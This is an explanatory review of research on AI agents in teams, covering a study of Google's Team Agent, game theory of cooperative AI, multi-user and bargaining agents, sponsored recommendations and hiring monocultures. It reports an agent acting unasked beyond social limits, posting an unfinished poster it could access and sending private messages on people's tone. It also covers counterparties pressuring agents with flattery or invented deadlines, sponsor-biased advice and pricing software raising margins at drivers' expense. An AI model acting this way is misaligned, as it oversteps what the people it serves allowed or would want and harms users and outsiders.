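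Working beside AI can make people feel more responsible. The first experiment in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) concerned discrimination in processing bank loans. On a scale from 0 to 100, people accepted 47.8 points of responsibility when their teammate was an AI and 40.8 when it was a person. Wiles and colleagues found the opposite among managers whose organisations already had AI "employees". Perhaps people find it harder to share blame with an AI until their employer puts it on the organisation chart.

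### An agent in the team chat

Most of these experiments involved strangers who worked together for less than an hour. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, published in September 2026 by Rida Qadri, Remi Denton and colleagues at Google, concerns teams that already existed. More than 20 teams at a large technology company added an agent called Team Agent to their shared chats and documents, and over five months it wrote more than 11,000 responses. It had its own account, so a team could give it the same access as a human colleague. It filed bugs, arranged meetings, summarised discussions and commented on people's tone, often without being asked.

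The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of these teams, deliberately including both admirers and critics of the agent. The interviews therefore show what kinds of trouble arose but not how common each was. The researchers sort the trouble into three "collisions", which concern the unwritten rules of work, people's relationship to the agent, and people's control over their own work.

Many of the unwritten rules were about documents. Team Agent treated every file in a shared folder as current, and cited old or speculative notes "like it's the law of the land", one participant said. It also left comments flagging differences between successive drafts as errors. One morning, developers arrived to many notifications and stopped work to deal with them.

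The agent also had too little information about who does what. It tagged one team's vice-president in 16 separate engineering bugs, though executives don't normally fix bugs. When another employee told colleagues that a poster was going well and they would see it soon, Team Agent promptly posted a link to the unfinished poster. The agent was allowed to open it because it was in the team's folder, but a human colleague would probably have understood that the employee didn't want anyone to see it yet.

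A rule that prevents this is hard to write. The developers had blocked the agent from using private conversations in group chats, but some participants found that this made it less useful. One pointed out that a good programme manager uses what people say in private to decide how to act in the group, without repeating it. Another said that even engineers couldn't always tell which information to share widely.

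Some of the agent's actions changed how people treated each other. When colleagues had a lively debate, the agent mistook it for a conflict and proposed that they meet, so they had to decline a meeting with each other that neither had wanted. One participant described a "bystander effect". If someone asked for help in the chat and the agent responded, colleagues assumed the request was being handled and said nothing, even when the agent was no help. Their silence resembles free riding, though they may have been willing to help.

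Others became less candid. After the agent sent private messages about people's tone, one participant felt they had to be "super positive all the time". Another compared the agent to Big Brother and thought the team had started using its chat less. A third had moved discussions about hiring to a space without the agent.

But Team Agent sometimes improved relations. It persuaded two people who were monopolising a channel of 1,500 members to move to a side thread. When a technical lead asked it for a good design document, it found one that a participant had sent a month earlier but that had got lost in the chat, and the lead approved the document.

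All of this comes from interviews at one company, whose staff are unusually willing to experiment with AI. Qadri and colleagues did not check whether the teams really wrote less or helped each other less, which chat records from before and after the agent arrived could show. Some of the agent's developers also co-wrote the paper. These developers saw only the final findings and anonymised quotations, and the researchers who ran the study had not worked on the agent. But both groups belonged to the same company.

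### Teammate, intern or something else

The people who used Team Agent disagreed about what it was. One said, "My teammates are humans, Team Agent is not a human." Members of another team gave it a name and female pronouns, and one spoke of its "soul". When an engineering lead told it in public to stop talking, it sent the lead a private message asking for such criticism in private. The lead was impressed and showed the message to the group, and one colleague concluded, "It has a feeling."

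Participants also disagreed about the agent's rank. One compared it to an intern with nine people telling it what to do. Several resented taking direction from it, and one insisted that feedback on people's conduct was a manager's job. But another participant, a manager, saw an advantage in letting the agent give such feedback, because it might speak up about a manager's bad behaviour when no human colleague dared to.

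Qadri and colleagues argue that organisations should treat such an agent as a new kind of organisational actor rather than as either a tool or a teammate. They say it can take initiative and has a place in the organisation, but it has no experiences, no stake in its relationships and no grasp of unwritten social rules.

Of these three shortcomings, the most important for organisations is the one Groom and Nass pointed out, that an agent has nothing at stake. People usually keep each other in line through reputation and shame, which don't work on an agent, however tactful it becomes. The poor grasp of social rules is a finding about one agent in 2026, and later ones may do much better. Interviews with users can't establish whether an agent has experiences, and little in the recommendations depends on it.

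### Autonomy as something to earn

Several participants thought the agent had too much freedom from the start. One noted that new employees get easy tasks first and more power once they do these well. Another complained that the agent "hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space". Some teams set their own limits. One team treated the agent as a new hire and gave it low-risk tasks inside the team's chat, where members could easily correct its mistakes.

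Qadri and colleagues recommend that teams normally begin by restricting what an agent may do unasked, then relax the restrictions as it proves competent. This is sensible, but a team can infer less from an agent's good record than from a person's. One participant observed that agents can be excellent at debugging and still get all the social norms wrong, a combination seldom found in people. A team should therefore grant autonomy separately for each kind of action, since an agent that files accurate bug reports may not know whom to tag in them.

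The track record also has to be fairly long. Suppose a team checks 50 bug reports before the agent files them, and all 50 are right. The agent's true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent filing 20 reports a day without supervision would file more than one bad report a day on average. A team might accept this for bug reports but not for messages to customers.

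Another recommendation is that teams decide for themselves whether to adopt an agent, because people who felt that someone had imposed it on them had little patience with its mistakes. But formal consent isn't always enough. Each team had approved a list of people the agent could message privately, yet one participant couldn't remember anyone on the team agreeing to receive the messages.

The study also recommends that teams agree on a code of conduct for working with the agent, which might reserve some spaces for people, and that organisations state who answers for its actions. Software should give agents their own kind of permissions, mark what they have done and make it easy to undo. These changes would have helped the developers with their pile of comments, but not the employee with the poster, because colleagues had already seen it.

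### What a task score leaves out

Suppose the company had judged Team Agent by the number of genuine bugs it reported. If all 16 of the bugs in which it tagged the vice-president were genuine, each would have raised its score. The score would have left out the interruptions to the vice-president, whose work was not being measured, and the fact that people had grown guarded in the chat. A score can also leave out benefits. In the experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, for example, participants reported more positive emotions when they worked with AI, which would not show up in a measure of the quality of their proposals.

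Researchers who study teams have measured more than performance for decades. They have questionnaires on cohesion, belonging and psychological safety. Yan and colleagues used one from 1999 to detect the harm done by contrarian AIs, and they recommend that anyone who evaluates an AI system for group work measure psychological safety, perceived fairness and inclusion as well as accuracy. Others have begun to test the agents' social skills. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) introduces a benchmark that scores agents on skills such as handling conflict, and one of the failures it records is never mentioning that a teammate quietly needs help. The benchmark is useful to buyers, but it doesn't measure how the people around the agent fare.

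The reply works well for relations inside a team if researchers measure them more than once. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 17 student teams over five weekly sessions with an AI member that took about 30% of the turns. In some teams the AI challenged hasty agreement, and in others it encouraged quieter members to speak. Students rated the encouraging version less helpful in every analysed session. But the teams with the encouraging AI rated themselves lower than the others at first, and higher by the end, on how well they combined ideas and dealt with disagreements.

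Relations improved most in the teams that found the AI least helpful, so Nixon and colleagues suggest that students may have bonded over having to put up with it. Some students called the encouraging version an "annoying cheerleader". Because every team had an AI member, the study can't show whether the loss of belonging in the mountain-rescue experiment would fade with time.

The reply is harder to extend to people outside the team. A questionnaire on cohesion goes to the team's members, so it would probably never reach a vice-president who gets 16 unwanted notifications, or a job applicant whose case the team now discusses in a separate chat. Researchers could question such people too, but they would first have to find out whom the agent affects, and they can't learn that from a list of the team's members.

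## What happens when the parties do not share a goal?

The people affected by an AI teammate do not always want the same things. The definition of a human-AI team assumes that at least the team's members do. None of the experiments Hughes and Habli reviewed deliberately gave people and AI systems opposing views.

Game theorists have terms for the cases those experiments leave out. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) sort situations by how far the parties' interests agree. In a *common-interest setting*, all parties rank the possible outcomes the same way. Suppose the link between the drone crew's navigator and its pilot has failed. The navigator has to plan a route along a ridge or through a valley, and the pilot has to guess which and prepare the aircraft for it. Each cell of the table gives the navigator's score, then the pilot's.

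| | Pilot prepares for ridge | Pilot prepares for valley |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator plans ridge | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Navigator plans valley | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both parties do best on the ridge, so they can fail only by misunderstanding each other. Shared mental models, calibrated trust and timely messages all help with this kind of problem.

In a *mixed-motive setting*, the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Pure conflict, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, as in chess, is rare. There are 144 different games for two players with two choices each, counting only how each player ranks the outcomes. Dafoe and colleagues point out that the players share some interest in the overwhelming majority of these games. Complete agreement is also unusual. Dafoe and colleagues describe a person and an AI system that pursues exactly what the person wants as "an edge case in the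 space of cooperation problems".

### Two good crews and one radio channel

Suppose two drone crews with different clients survey the same valley and send their photos over one radio channel. Each crew has people and an AI navigator. A crew can make a moderate claim on the channel, by compressing its photos and taking turns, or a heavy claim, by sending full-size photos whenever it likes. The table lists the first crew's payoff, then the second's.

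| | Second crew moderate | Second crew heavy |
|---|---|---|
| First crew moderate | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First crew heavy | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A heavy claim gives the crew that makes it 1 more and the other crew 2 less, whatever the other crew does. Crews that care only about their own photographs will therefore both make heavy claims and get 2 each, although both could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

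This can happen even when both crews work well internally. If each pilot trusts the navigator as much as it deserves, every message arrives on time, and the members of each crew agree on their goal, each crew will settle on a heavy claim without argument and carry it out perfectly. Someone who studied only one crew would see an excellent team with a disappointing score, and might well recommend a better navigator.

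Better navigators can leave both crews worse off. Suppose the navigators are clumsy at first, so a crew that attempts a heavy claim succeeds only half the time and otherwise ends up with a moderate one. If both crews try, each averages 2.5. The first crew then buys software that always succeeds, which raises its average to 3 and cuts the second crew's to 1.5. When the second crew buys the same software, both average 2. Each purchase helped the crew that made it, but both crews now average less than the 2.5 they started with.

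Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that aligning each AI agent with its own user doesn't prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure. *Miscoordination* occurs when agents share an objective but fail to achieve it, for example when the navigator plans for the ridge and the pilot prepares for the valley. *Conflict* is any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that could be better for one party without being worse for another. Two heavy claims count as conflict, because two moderate ones would be better for both crews. *Collusion* is cooperation that other people have good reason not to want, such as an agreement between competitors to keep prices high.

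This definition of conflict covers both overfishing and war, but it leaves out some unfair outcomes. If one crew takes 4 and leaves the other with 1, the second crew would probably call that conflict, but it doesn't meet the definition because no alternative would help the second crew without hurting the first.

To demonstrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on the American convention of moving right for emergency vehicles and another on the Indian convention of moving left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. They illustrate conflict with GovSim, a benchmark in which language models share a fishing lake or a pasture, or manage industrial pollution. The most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

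All these models are now old, and newer ones may do much better. Hammond and colleagues expect agents that communicate and reason better to miscoordinate less. But where the agents' objectives are themselves the problem, greater ability may produce worse outcomes, as it did for the two crews. Research on human-AI teams has mostly been about miscoordination, the failure that better AI is most likely to fix.

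### Ways out of the dilemma

Dafoe and colleagues propose a field of research, *cooperative AI*, on how people and machines can find ways to improve their joint welfare. They organise it around four things cooperation may require: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions.

Understanding each other's preferences is sometimes enough for two parties to coordinate. In one of their examples, two researchers each choose a problem to work on. One prefers a particular problem, and the other is happy with either as long as they work together. Once the flexible researcher knows what the other prefers, both will choose that problem. More understanding would not help the drone crews, because they already fully understand each other's interests.

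Communication helps if the parties have no reason to mislead each other. The crews could promise to make moderate claims, but each would gain by breaking its promise, so neither should rely much on the other's promise.

Commitment could solve the problem. If the first crew can bind itself to make a moderate claim if, and only if, the second crew does, the second crew gets 3 by being moderate and 2 otherwise, so it will be moderate. Software might make such commitments easier, for example by letting each crew inspect the code that controls the other's transmissions. Hammond and colleagues say that many of the results on this kind of transparency are still theoretical.

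Institutions are the rules, norms and organisations that structure what people do, and they can change the payoffs. If the owner of the channel charges 1.5 for a heavy claim, a crew that makes one gets 2.5 instead of 4, or 0.5 instead of 2, and moderation becomes the better choice in both cases. Repeated dealings can have a similar effect. Suppose each crew would respond to a single heavy claim by making heavy claims from then on. A crew that cheated would gain 1 today but lose 1 on every later day that they share the channel, so on average it would lose more than it gained if there is always a better than even chance of another such day.

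These abilities can also do harm. A crew that can make a believable promise can usually also make a believable threat, for example to flood the channel unless the other crew pays. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that some cooperative capabilities are closely related to coercive ones, and that people can cooperate to shut others out.

In a 2021 commentary in *Nature*, *Cooperative AI*, Dafoe and five co-authors repeated the case for the field and argued that scientists need to reconceive AI as "deeply social". According to the University of Waterloo, where one co-author works, they want AI researchers to study norms and the social tools that promote cooperation, and to work with psychologists, lawyers, historians and economists.

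The 2020 paper makes a distinction that helps explain how cooperative AI differs from research on teams. It calls the relationship between a person and the machine that serves them a "vertical" coordination problem, because the person's wishes take priority. Cooperative AI concerns "horizontal" problems, in which several people's preferences all count. Even if each drone crew solves its vertical problem very well, the horizontal problem between the crews remains.

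### How much do the crews need to share?

The two crews can escape the dilemma without having identical interests. When one crew makes a heavy claim, the other loses twice as many photographs as the first gains, so a crew will choose moderation if it values the other's photographs more than half as much as its own.

*The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2023) studies how far learning programs (agents) should share interests with their team and with everyone else. An agent's *credo* is a set of three weights, adding up to 1, for its own reward, its team's average reward and the whole population's average reward. For example, if an agent with weights of 0.2, 0 and 0.8 earns 10 and the population averages 5, it learns as if it had earned 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5, or 6.

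Six agents, in three teams of two, played a game called Cleanup. They earned a point for each apple they picked, but apples grew only if some agents spent time cleaning a river, and cleaning earned no points. The last column of the table describes typical runs.

| Weight on self, team, everyone | Average reward | What the agents learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 230.3 | Four clean, two pick |
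| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 305.5 | Two clean, four pick |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 249.8 | Too few clean |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 299.4 | Two clean, four pick |

Entirely selfish agents did worst, but agents that cared only about the whole population also did surprisingly badly. A little self-interest raised the average reward by 33%, and strong loyalty to the team raised it by 30%. When all the agents shared all their rewards, those that cleaned received so much from the pickers that they never learned to pick apples. Radke and colleagues suspect that an agent has more trouble working out which of its own actions helped when more agents share the reward.

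This finding is therefore more about learning than about interests. Agents that could find the best plan would lose nothing by aiming for the whole population's reward, since the researchers measured that reward. The experiment also involved no people, and every agent had the same weights, so it gives managers no reason to encourage selfishness.

In another of their experiments, 25 agents in five teams met in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. When helping required little sacrifice relative to its benefit, agents that cared only about their own team learned to cooperate with almost everyone, although the theory predicted that they wouldn't. They cooperated less as the sacrifice grew. So loyal teams don't always end up exploiting each other, at least while they are still learning.

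### Several people, one agent

Interests can also conflict inside a team, when several members instruct the same agent, as they did with Google's Team Agent.

In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on problems of this kind. In one example, a chief executive tells the agent to halt work on a new model and draft an announcement, while an engineer asks it to continue the work and post updates on a personal blog. The agent should follow the person with more authority and the company's overall interests. Part of the difficulty is technical, because the chat interfaces the researchers used had no separate roles for different users. They had to put everyone's messages, labelled by name, into a single user turn.

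Nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 94.2% to 91.2% for GLM-5.3, the best model overall. It was harder for the models to keep one user's secrets from another while still being useful. When guarding confidential information such as salaries, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for privacy but only 60.4 for helping the people entitled to an answer. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of a conversation to 91.1 in the tenth.

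These users were simulated, and the benchmark has a rule for settling each dispute. Yang and colleagues stress that they rank people by authority for the test and do not recommend it as a practice. In many teams, the difficult disagreements are between equals. If the pilot wants to save fuel and the photographer, who is of equal rank, wants another pass over the target, an agent that always obeys the senior person has no way to choose between them.

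### The user and the company behind the agent

The company that builds or deploys an agent may want something its user doesn't. Evans and colleagues made this point about employers, and it also applies to advertising when someone asks a chatbot what to buy. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of AI companies that sell both advertising and subscriptions, gives the example of a sponsored comparison that favours a product less suited to the user. A more capable model can make both the help and the advertising more effective, because it is better at inferring what the user is looking for.

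*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations, testing twelve language models. Adding about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words) to the user's request removed the bias towards sponsored products in every model, but this remedy didn't apply to harmful sponsored products.

The remedy takes little effort, but users won't ask for a table unless they suspect a bias. The experiments also show how sponsorship can affect a model's advice, but they don't measure how often companies let this happen. *Monetizing Intelligence* reports that the US senator Edward Markey questioned seven major AI companies about their advertising safeguards and introduced a bill to ban chatbot advertising to minors.

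A company can lose users' trust by disclosing that its AI system advertises. *Monetizing Intelligence* cites an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which people trusted an AI system less after it disclosed advertising for a product they had asked about, because it seemed less neutral. If the system's advice really is less neutral, their lower trust is better calibrated.

### Agents that bargain for people

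When two people send agents to bargain, each agent should serve the person who sent it while talking mostly to someone else. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) calls this the "multi-party loyalty problem". The other party may flatter the agent, pressure it or invent a deadline to get information or concessions. Common tests miss the problem because in them the person talking to the agent is also the person it should help.

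Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a test of such bargaining with real goods, in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, each of whom had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted, and then the agents negotiated without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people came to the office to exchange the items, which included a snowboard and some ping-pong balls.

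Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, whose deals were hypothetical. In two of the four versions, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. One broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

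The employees hardly noticed the difference, rating Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. Nobody lost money from this, because Anthropic carried out only the deals from a market where every agent was Opus. The participants were also colleagues who had volunteered. But the result is a reason to be careful about judging an agent by its user's satisfaction, since a person can be happy with an agent that is losing to someone else's.

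Bargaining can leave everyone better off, even though the parties compete over price. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three and could use an AI advisor, coach or delegate. The AI's proposals created more total gain than people's own. But people often changed or ignored its suggestions and drifted back towards the trades that people usually make. Those who let the AI act for them avoided this, though the evidence that they personally gained is only suggestive.

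Researchers are still working out how to measure whether an agent serves the person it represents. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares agents in supply-chain negotiations with game theory's predictions for bargainers who each do the best they can for their own side. This matters because a firm that automates thousands of small negotiations will repeat any systematic mistake in all of them.

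*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) starts from the law of agency, which requires an agent to be loyal and candid, stay within its authority and keep confidences. The usual measures of success don't test any of these duties. Suppose an agent is selling a bicycle for someone who would accept $40, and the buyer would pay $60. If the agent reveals the $40 limit and sells at that price, it has closed the deal and the total gain from trade is $20, the same as at any price between $40 and $60, but the buyer gets all of it. The benchmark uses fixed rules for how the other side responds to a disclosure, so researchers can calculate what each disclosure costs.

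### The team and people outside it

A person and an agent can share a goal and achieve it at someone else's expense. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. The user is happy, but other people can't get a table.

A well-documented case of harm to outsiders predates today's agents. Around 2017, many German petrol stations began using software that adjusted prices in response to competitors and other data. Hammond and colleagues report that this raised margins by 28% in places with two competing stations. If each station's manager and software are a human-AI team, both teams did well by the usual measure, at drivers' expense.

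Whether restraint is good therefore depends on who else it affects. When two drone crews each make a moderate claim on a radio channel, nobody loses. But if the "heavy claim" is a price cut that wins customers from a rival, two moderate claims mean that neither firm cuts its price, which is what competition law exists to prevent. The two parties' payoffs could be the same in both cases, because the table leaves out the effect on customers.

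### Is most work close enough to common interest?

Defenders of the team model can reply that these cases are unusual. An analyst and an agent preparing a spreadsheet both need the figures to be right, and so does their employer. Small differences of interest are normal in human teams too. Two footballers may both want to win, but each may want to be the one who scores. Richter and Schwabe accept that AI will have to work among people with competing incentives, but still think the word "team" is worth keeping.

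The reply is probably right about most individual tasks. An organisation can check this claim, but good coordination isn't enough to establish it. Nandi and Eliott (2025) observe in *Cooperation as a Black Box* that people often mistake coordinated behaviour for cooperation and assume a shared intention that isn't there.

A better check starts by listing everyone who instructs the agent, supplies it, pays for it or is affected by the results, and asking them separately to rank the likely outcomes. For the agent that files bug reports, the options might be no agent, one that reports only to the developers, or one that also tells their manager how many mistakes each developer makes. The developers might prefer the private reports, then no agent, then the counts. The manager might prefer the counts, then the private reports, then no agent. Both prefer private reports to no agent, so the team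 model should work well for an agent that only reports privately, but it will work badly if the manager also gets the counts.

People may not admit what they want, and a supplier may not answer, so the organisation should also test the agent. It can give the agent the same request with and without a sponsor, or with users who agree and users who don't, and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, and the people outside the team have no complaint, it is reasonable to treat the work as common-interest. The organisation would need to repeat the test when the incentives change, for example if the supplier starts to sell advertising.

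## What effects appear only across many teams?

An ecosystem-level effect arises from many people and AI systems acting on one another, and nobody can see it by studying one team. Some of these effects depend on how many other teams use the same AI system or learn from one another's work. They can occur without bad teamwork or conflicting interests, so an organisation can miss them even after confirming that everyone in a team wants the same thing and that nobody outside objects.

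Suppose five employers each have a recruiter and an AI model that screen applications together, and each team wrongly rejects 10% of suited applicants. If the teams' errors are independent, the chance that all five reject a suited applicant who applies to each of them is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. If the teams all use one model and make the same errors, the chance is 0.1. The table applies these chances to 100,000 suited applicants who each apply to all five employers.

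| | Independent errors | Same errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections in total | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| People with at least one wrong rejection | 40,951 | 10,000 |
| People with five wrong rejections | 1 | 10,000 |

An auditor would find a 10% error rate in both cases, whether they examined one employer or all five separately. To see the difference, they would have to follow the same applicants from one employer to the next.

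Researchers use the term *algorithmic monoculture* for widespread reliance on the same or similar algorithms. The analogy is with farming, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest if everyone plants the same crop.

### How far AI errors overlap

Real AI systems fall somewhere between the two columns. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared three commercial systems on each of three tasks: recognising facial emotions, spoken commands and the sentiment of a text. It measured the rate of *systemic failures*, cases that all three systems get wrong. On one set of spoken commands, the systems had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors had been independent, about 2.7% of cases would have been systemic failures, but 12.9% were. The rate was higher than independence predicts in all eleven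 datasets.

Improving individual systems did little for the people whom every system failed. When one system improved from one year to the next, only about 10% of the cases it newly got right were cases that both its rivals got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of those it could have fixed. Amazon's sentiment program corrected 303 cases in one update, and for each of them at least one rival had already been right.

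People also make the same mistakes as each other. Toups and colleagues found that dermatologists' results on images of skin conditions were even more alike than the models'. Some images may be harder than others, so more overlap than independent errors would produce doesn't prove that shared software caused it.

Language models show a similar pattern. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, even if different companies had built them. An employer that switches to a better model from another supplier could therefore make more of the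 same mistakes as its competitors.

Comparing models in pairs can also understate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on a mathematics benchmark. All 67 failed the same 5.2% of problems, while their pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3%. The 5.2% figure comes from only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also count as a failure by every model. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly reports that a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent ones, and that all nine were wrong on 5.1% of items.

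Some of these measurements exaggerate the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from three companies on 568 questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. But good forecasters' errors would also be highly correlated by this measure. If two forecasters each give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both miss by 70 percentage points in the same direction, even if 30% was the best estimate anyone could have made.

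Using models from different developers seems an obvious remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why it may disappoint. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two hiring models each wrongly reject 10% of suited applicants, the share rejected by both is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. In one test, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. At those correlations, both hiring models would reject 4.2% of suited applicants if they came from the same family and 3.3% if they came from different families. But if the model from the other family had an error rate of 14%, the second figure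 would rise to 4.1%, and most of the benefit of using different families would be gone. The test itself asked models to judge factual claims. Both models accepted 9.8% of the false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in different-family pairs. In a second version of the test, different-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

### Rejection by every employer

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) followed real applicants from one employer to another, using records from pymetrics, a company whose algorithms screened applicants for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as planning and risk-taking. For each job, an algorithm compared their play with that of people already in the role to decide whether to recommend them.

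Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If applicants had been turned away independently at each position, at the average rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have got none. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them, about 21 people, got none. With independent decisions at the average rate, all 522 would probably have got at least one.

Few of these applicants were scored by the same algorithm twice. However, pymetrics kept each person's game results for 330 days, so different algorithms scored the same performance. Employers can therefore create a partial monoculture by using the same data, even if each has its own model.

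Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were. Some of the 21 may have been unsuitable for all ten jobs, in which case good judges would have agreed about them too. For comparison, the researchers used an earlier study that had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. In that study, rejection by every firm was about as common as it would be if the firms had decided independently. But the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the invented applicants were designed to be about equally appealing, which left few weak ones for the firms to agree on.

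The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 of its past applicants through 495 of its models, most of which had never assessed them. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But in a simulation where people applied more widely than they really had, though still to related jobs, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

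Pooling the records of many employers can hide problems as well as reveal them, so a study of the whole ecosystem still has to examine individual teams. Overall, the algorithms recommended Black applicants at 90% of the rate for White applicants, which satisfies the "four-fifths rule" that American regulators use to flag possible discrimination. But when each position was examined separately, 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants.

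Language models may produce a similar pattern. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten models before and after *post-training*, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions. Each model was given pairs of invented applicants and asked which to interview. The share of applicants excluded by all ten models rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it. Post-training also made the models better at matching qualifications to jobs, so some of the extra agreement probably reflects merit. But it made eight of the ten less favourable to older applicants, and exclusion rates ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% between demographic groups.

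### Models of the whole market

The studies above measure how often decisions coincide. Researchers mostly rely on mathematical models and simulations to work out how this affects a labour market.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that firms can end up with worse employees by sharing an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than any firm's own judgement. In the paper's model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use the shared algorithm.

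In a small example, two firms hire from the same three applicants, only one of whom is good. A firm's own judgement ranks the good applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. The algorithm ranks the good applicant first 66% of the time, second 20% and third 14%. The order of the other two applicants is random. Each cell of the table gives the first firm's percentage chance of hiring the good applicant, then the second firm's.

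| | Second firm uses own judgement | Second firm uses algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| First firm uses own judgement | 44, 44 | 41.9, 48.2 |
| First firm uses algorithm | 48.2, 41.9 | 43, 43 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does, but when both use it, both do worse than if neither had it. This happens because the firm that hires later inherits the algorithm's mistakes. If the algorithm's first choice was wrong, it picks the good applicant from the remaining two only 59% of the time (20 cases in 34), while a fresh, independent judgement would do so 70% of the time.

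This has the same structure as the two drone crews' dilemma over the radio channel, although neither firm needs to know the other exists. A study of either firm would correctly find that the algorithm improved its hiring, given what the other firm was doing. The loss disappears if the algorithm is good enough. If it ranked the good applicant first 70% of the time and second 20%, each firm would have a 45% chance of hiring that applicant when both used it, which is better than the original 44%.

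Raghavan has since criticised some of the stronger worries about monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be left without one whether or not firms share an algorithm, because a firm that can't hire its first choice hires the runner-up. Sharing an algorithm changes who is left out, and may make discrimination easier to find, since there is only one ranking to inspect. They accept that firms lose information when they give up a variety of judgements. Combining several algorithms into one could recover the lost information, though they are unsure whether this is practical.

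Kim and colleagues' simulated labour market supports both sides. When 20 firms used randomly chosen language models and each interviewed its top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' choices had been unrelated, only about 0.3% would have got none. But when each firm had one job to fill, successful applicants got jobs they liked better if every firm used the same model, because the same people received several offers and could choose among them. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models.

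Hedden and Raghavan's reply is convincing about the number of people in work, but it doesn't apply to services without a fixed number of places. If every hospital's system misses the same tumour, no other patient gets a correct diagnosis as a result. Even in hiring, an unchanging shared algorithm could leave the same people without work year after year, whereas varied judgements would spread the rejections across more people.

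### Better work, less variety

AI systems can also make teams' work more alike when their help is useful. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had people write short stories online and gave some of them story ideas from a language model. Readers found the stories written with these ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and less creative writers gained most. But these stories were also more similar to one another than the stories people wrote without AI ideas.

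Suppose 100 writers enter a competition for stories to appear in an anthology, and all ask the same model for a plot. The model has ten plots, all better than what most of the writers would have thought of. Each writer who takes one submits a better story, but the anthology's editor receives only ten plots. An experimenter who rated the stories one at a time would correctly report an improvement. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer benefits from the AI's ideas while the range of new stories shrinks.

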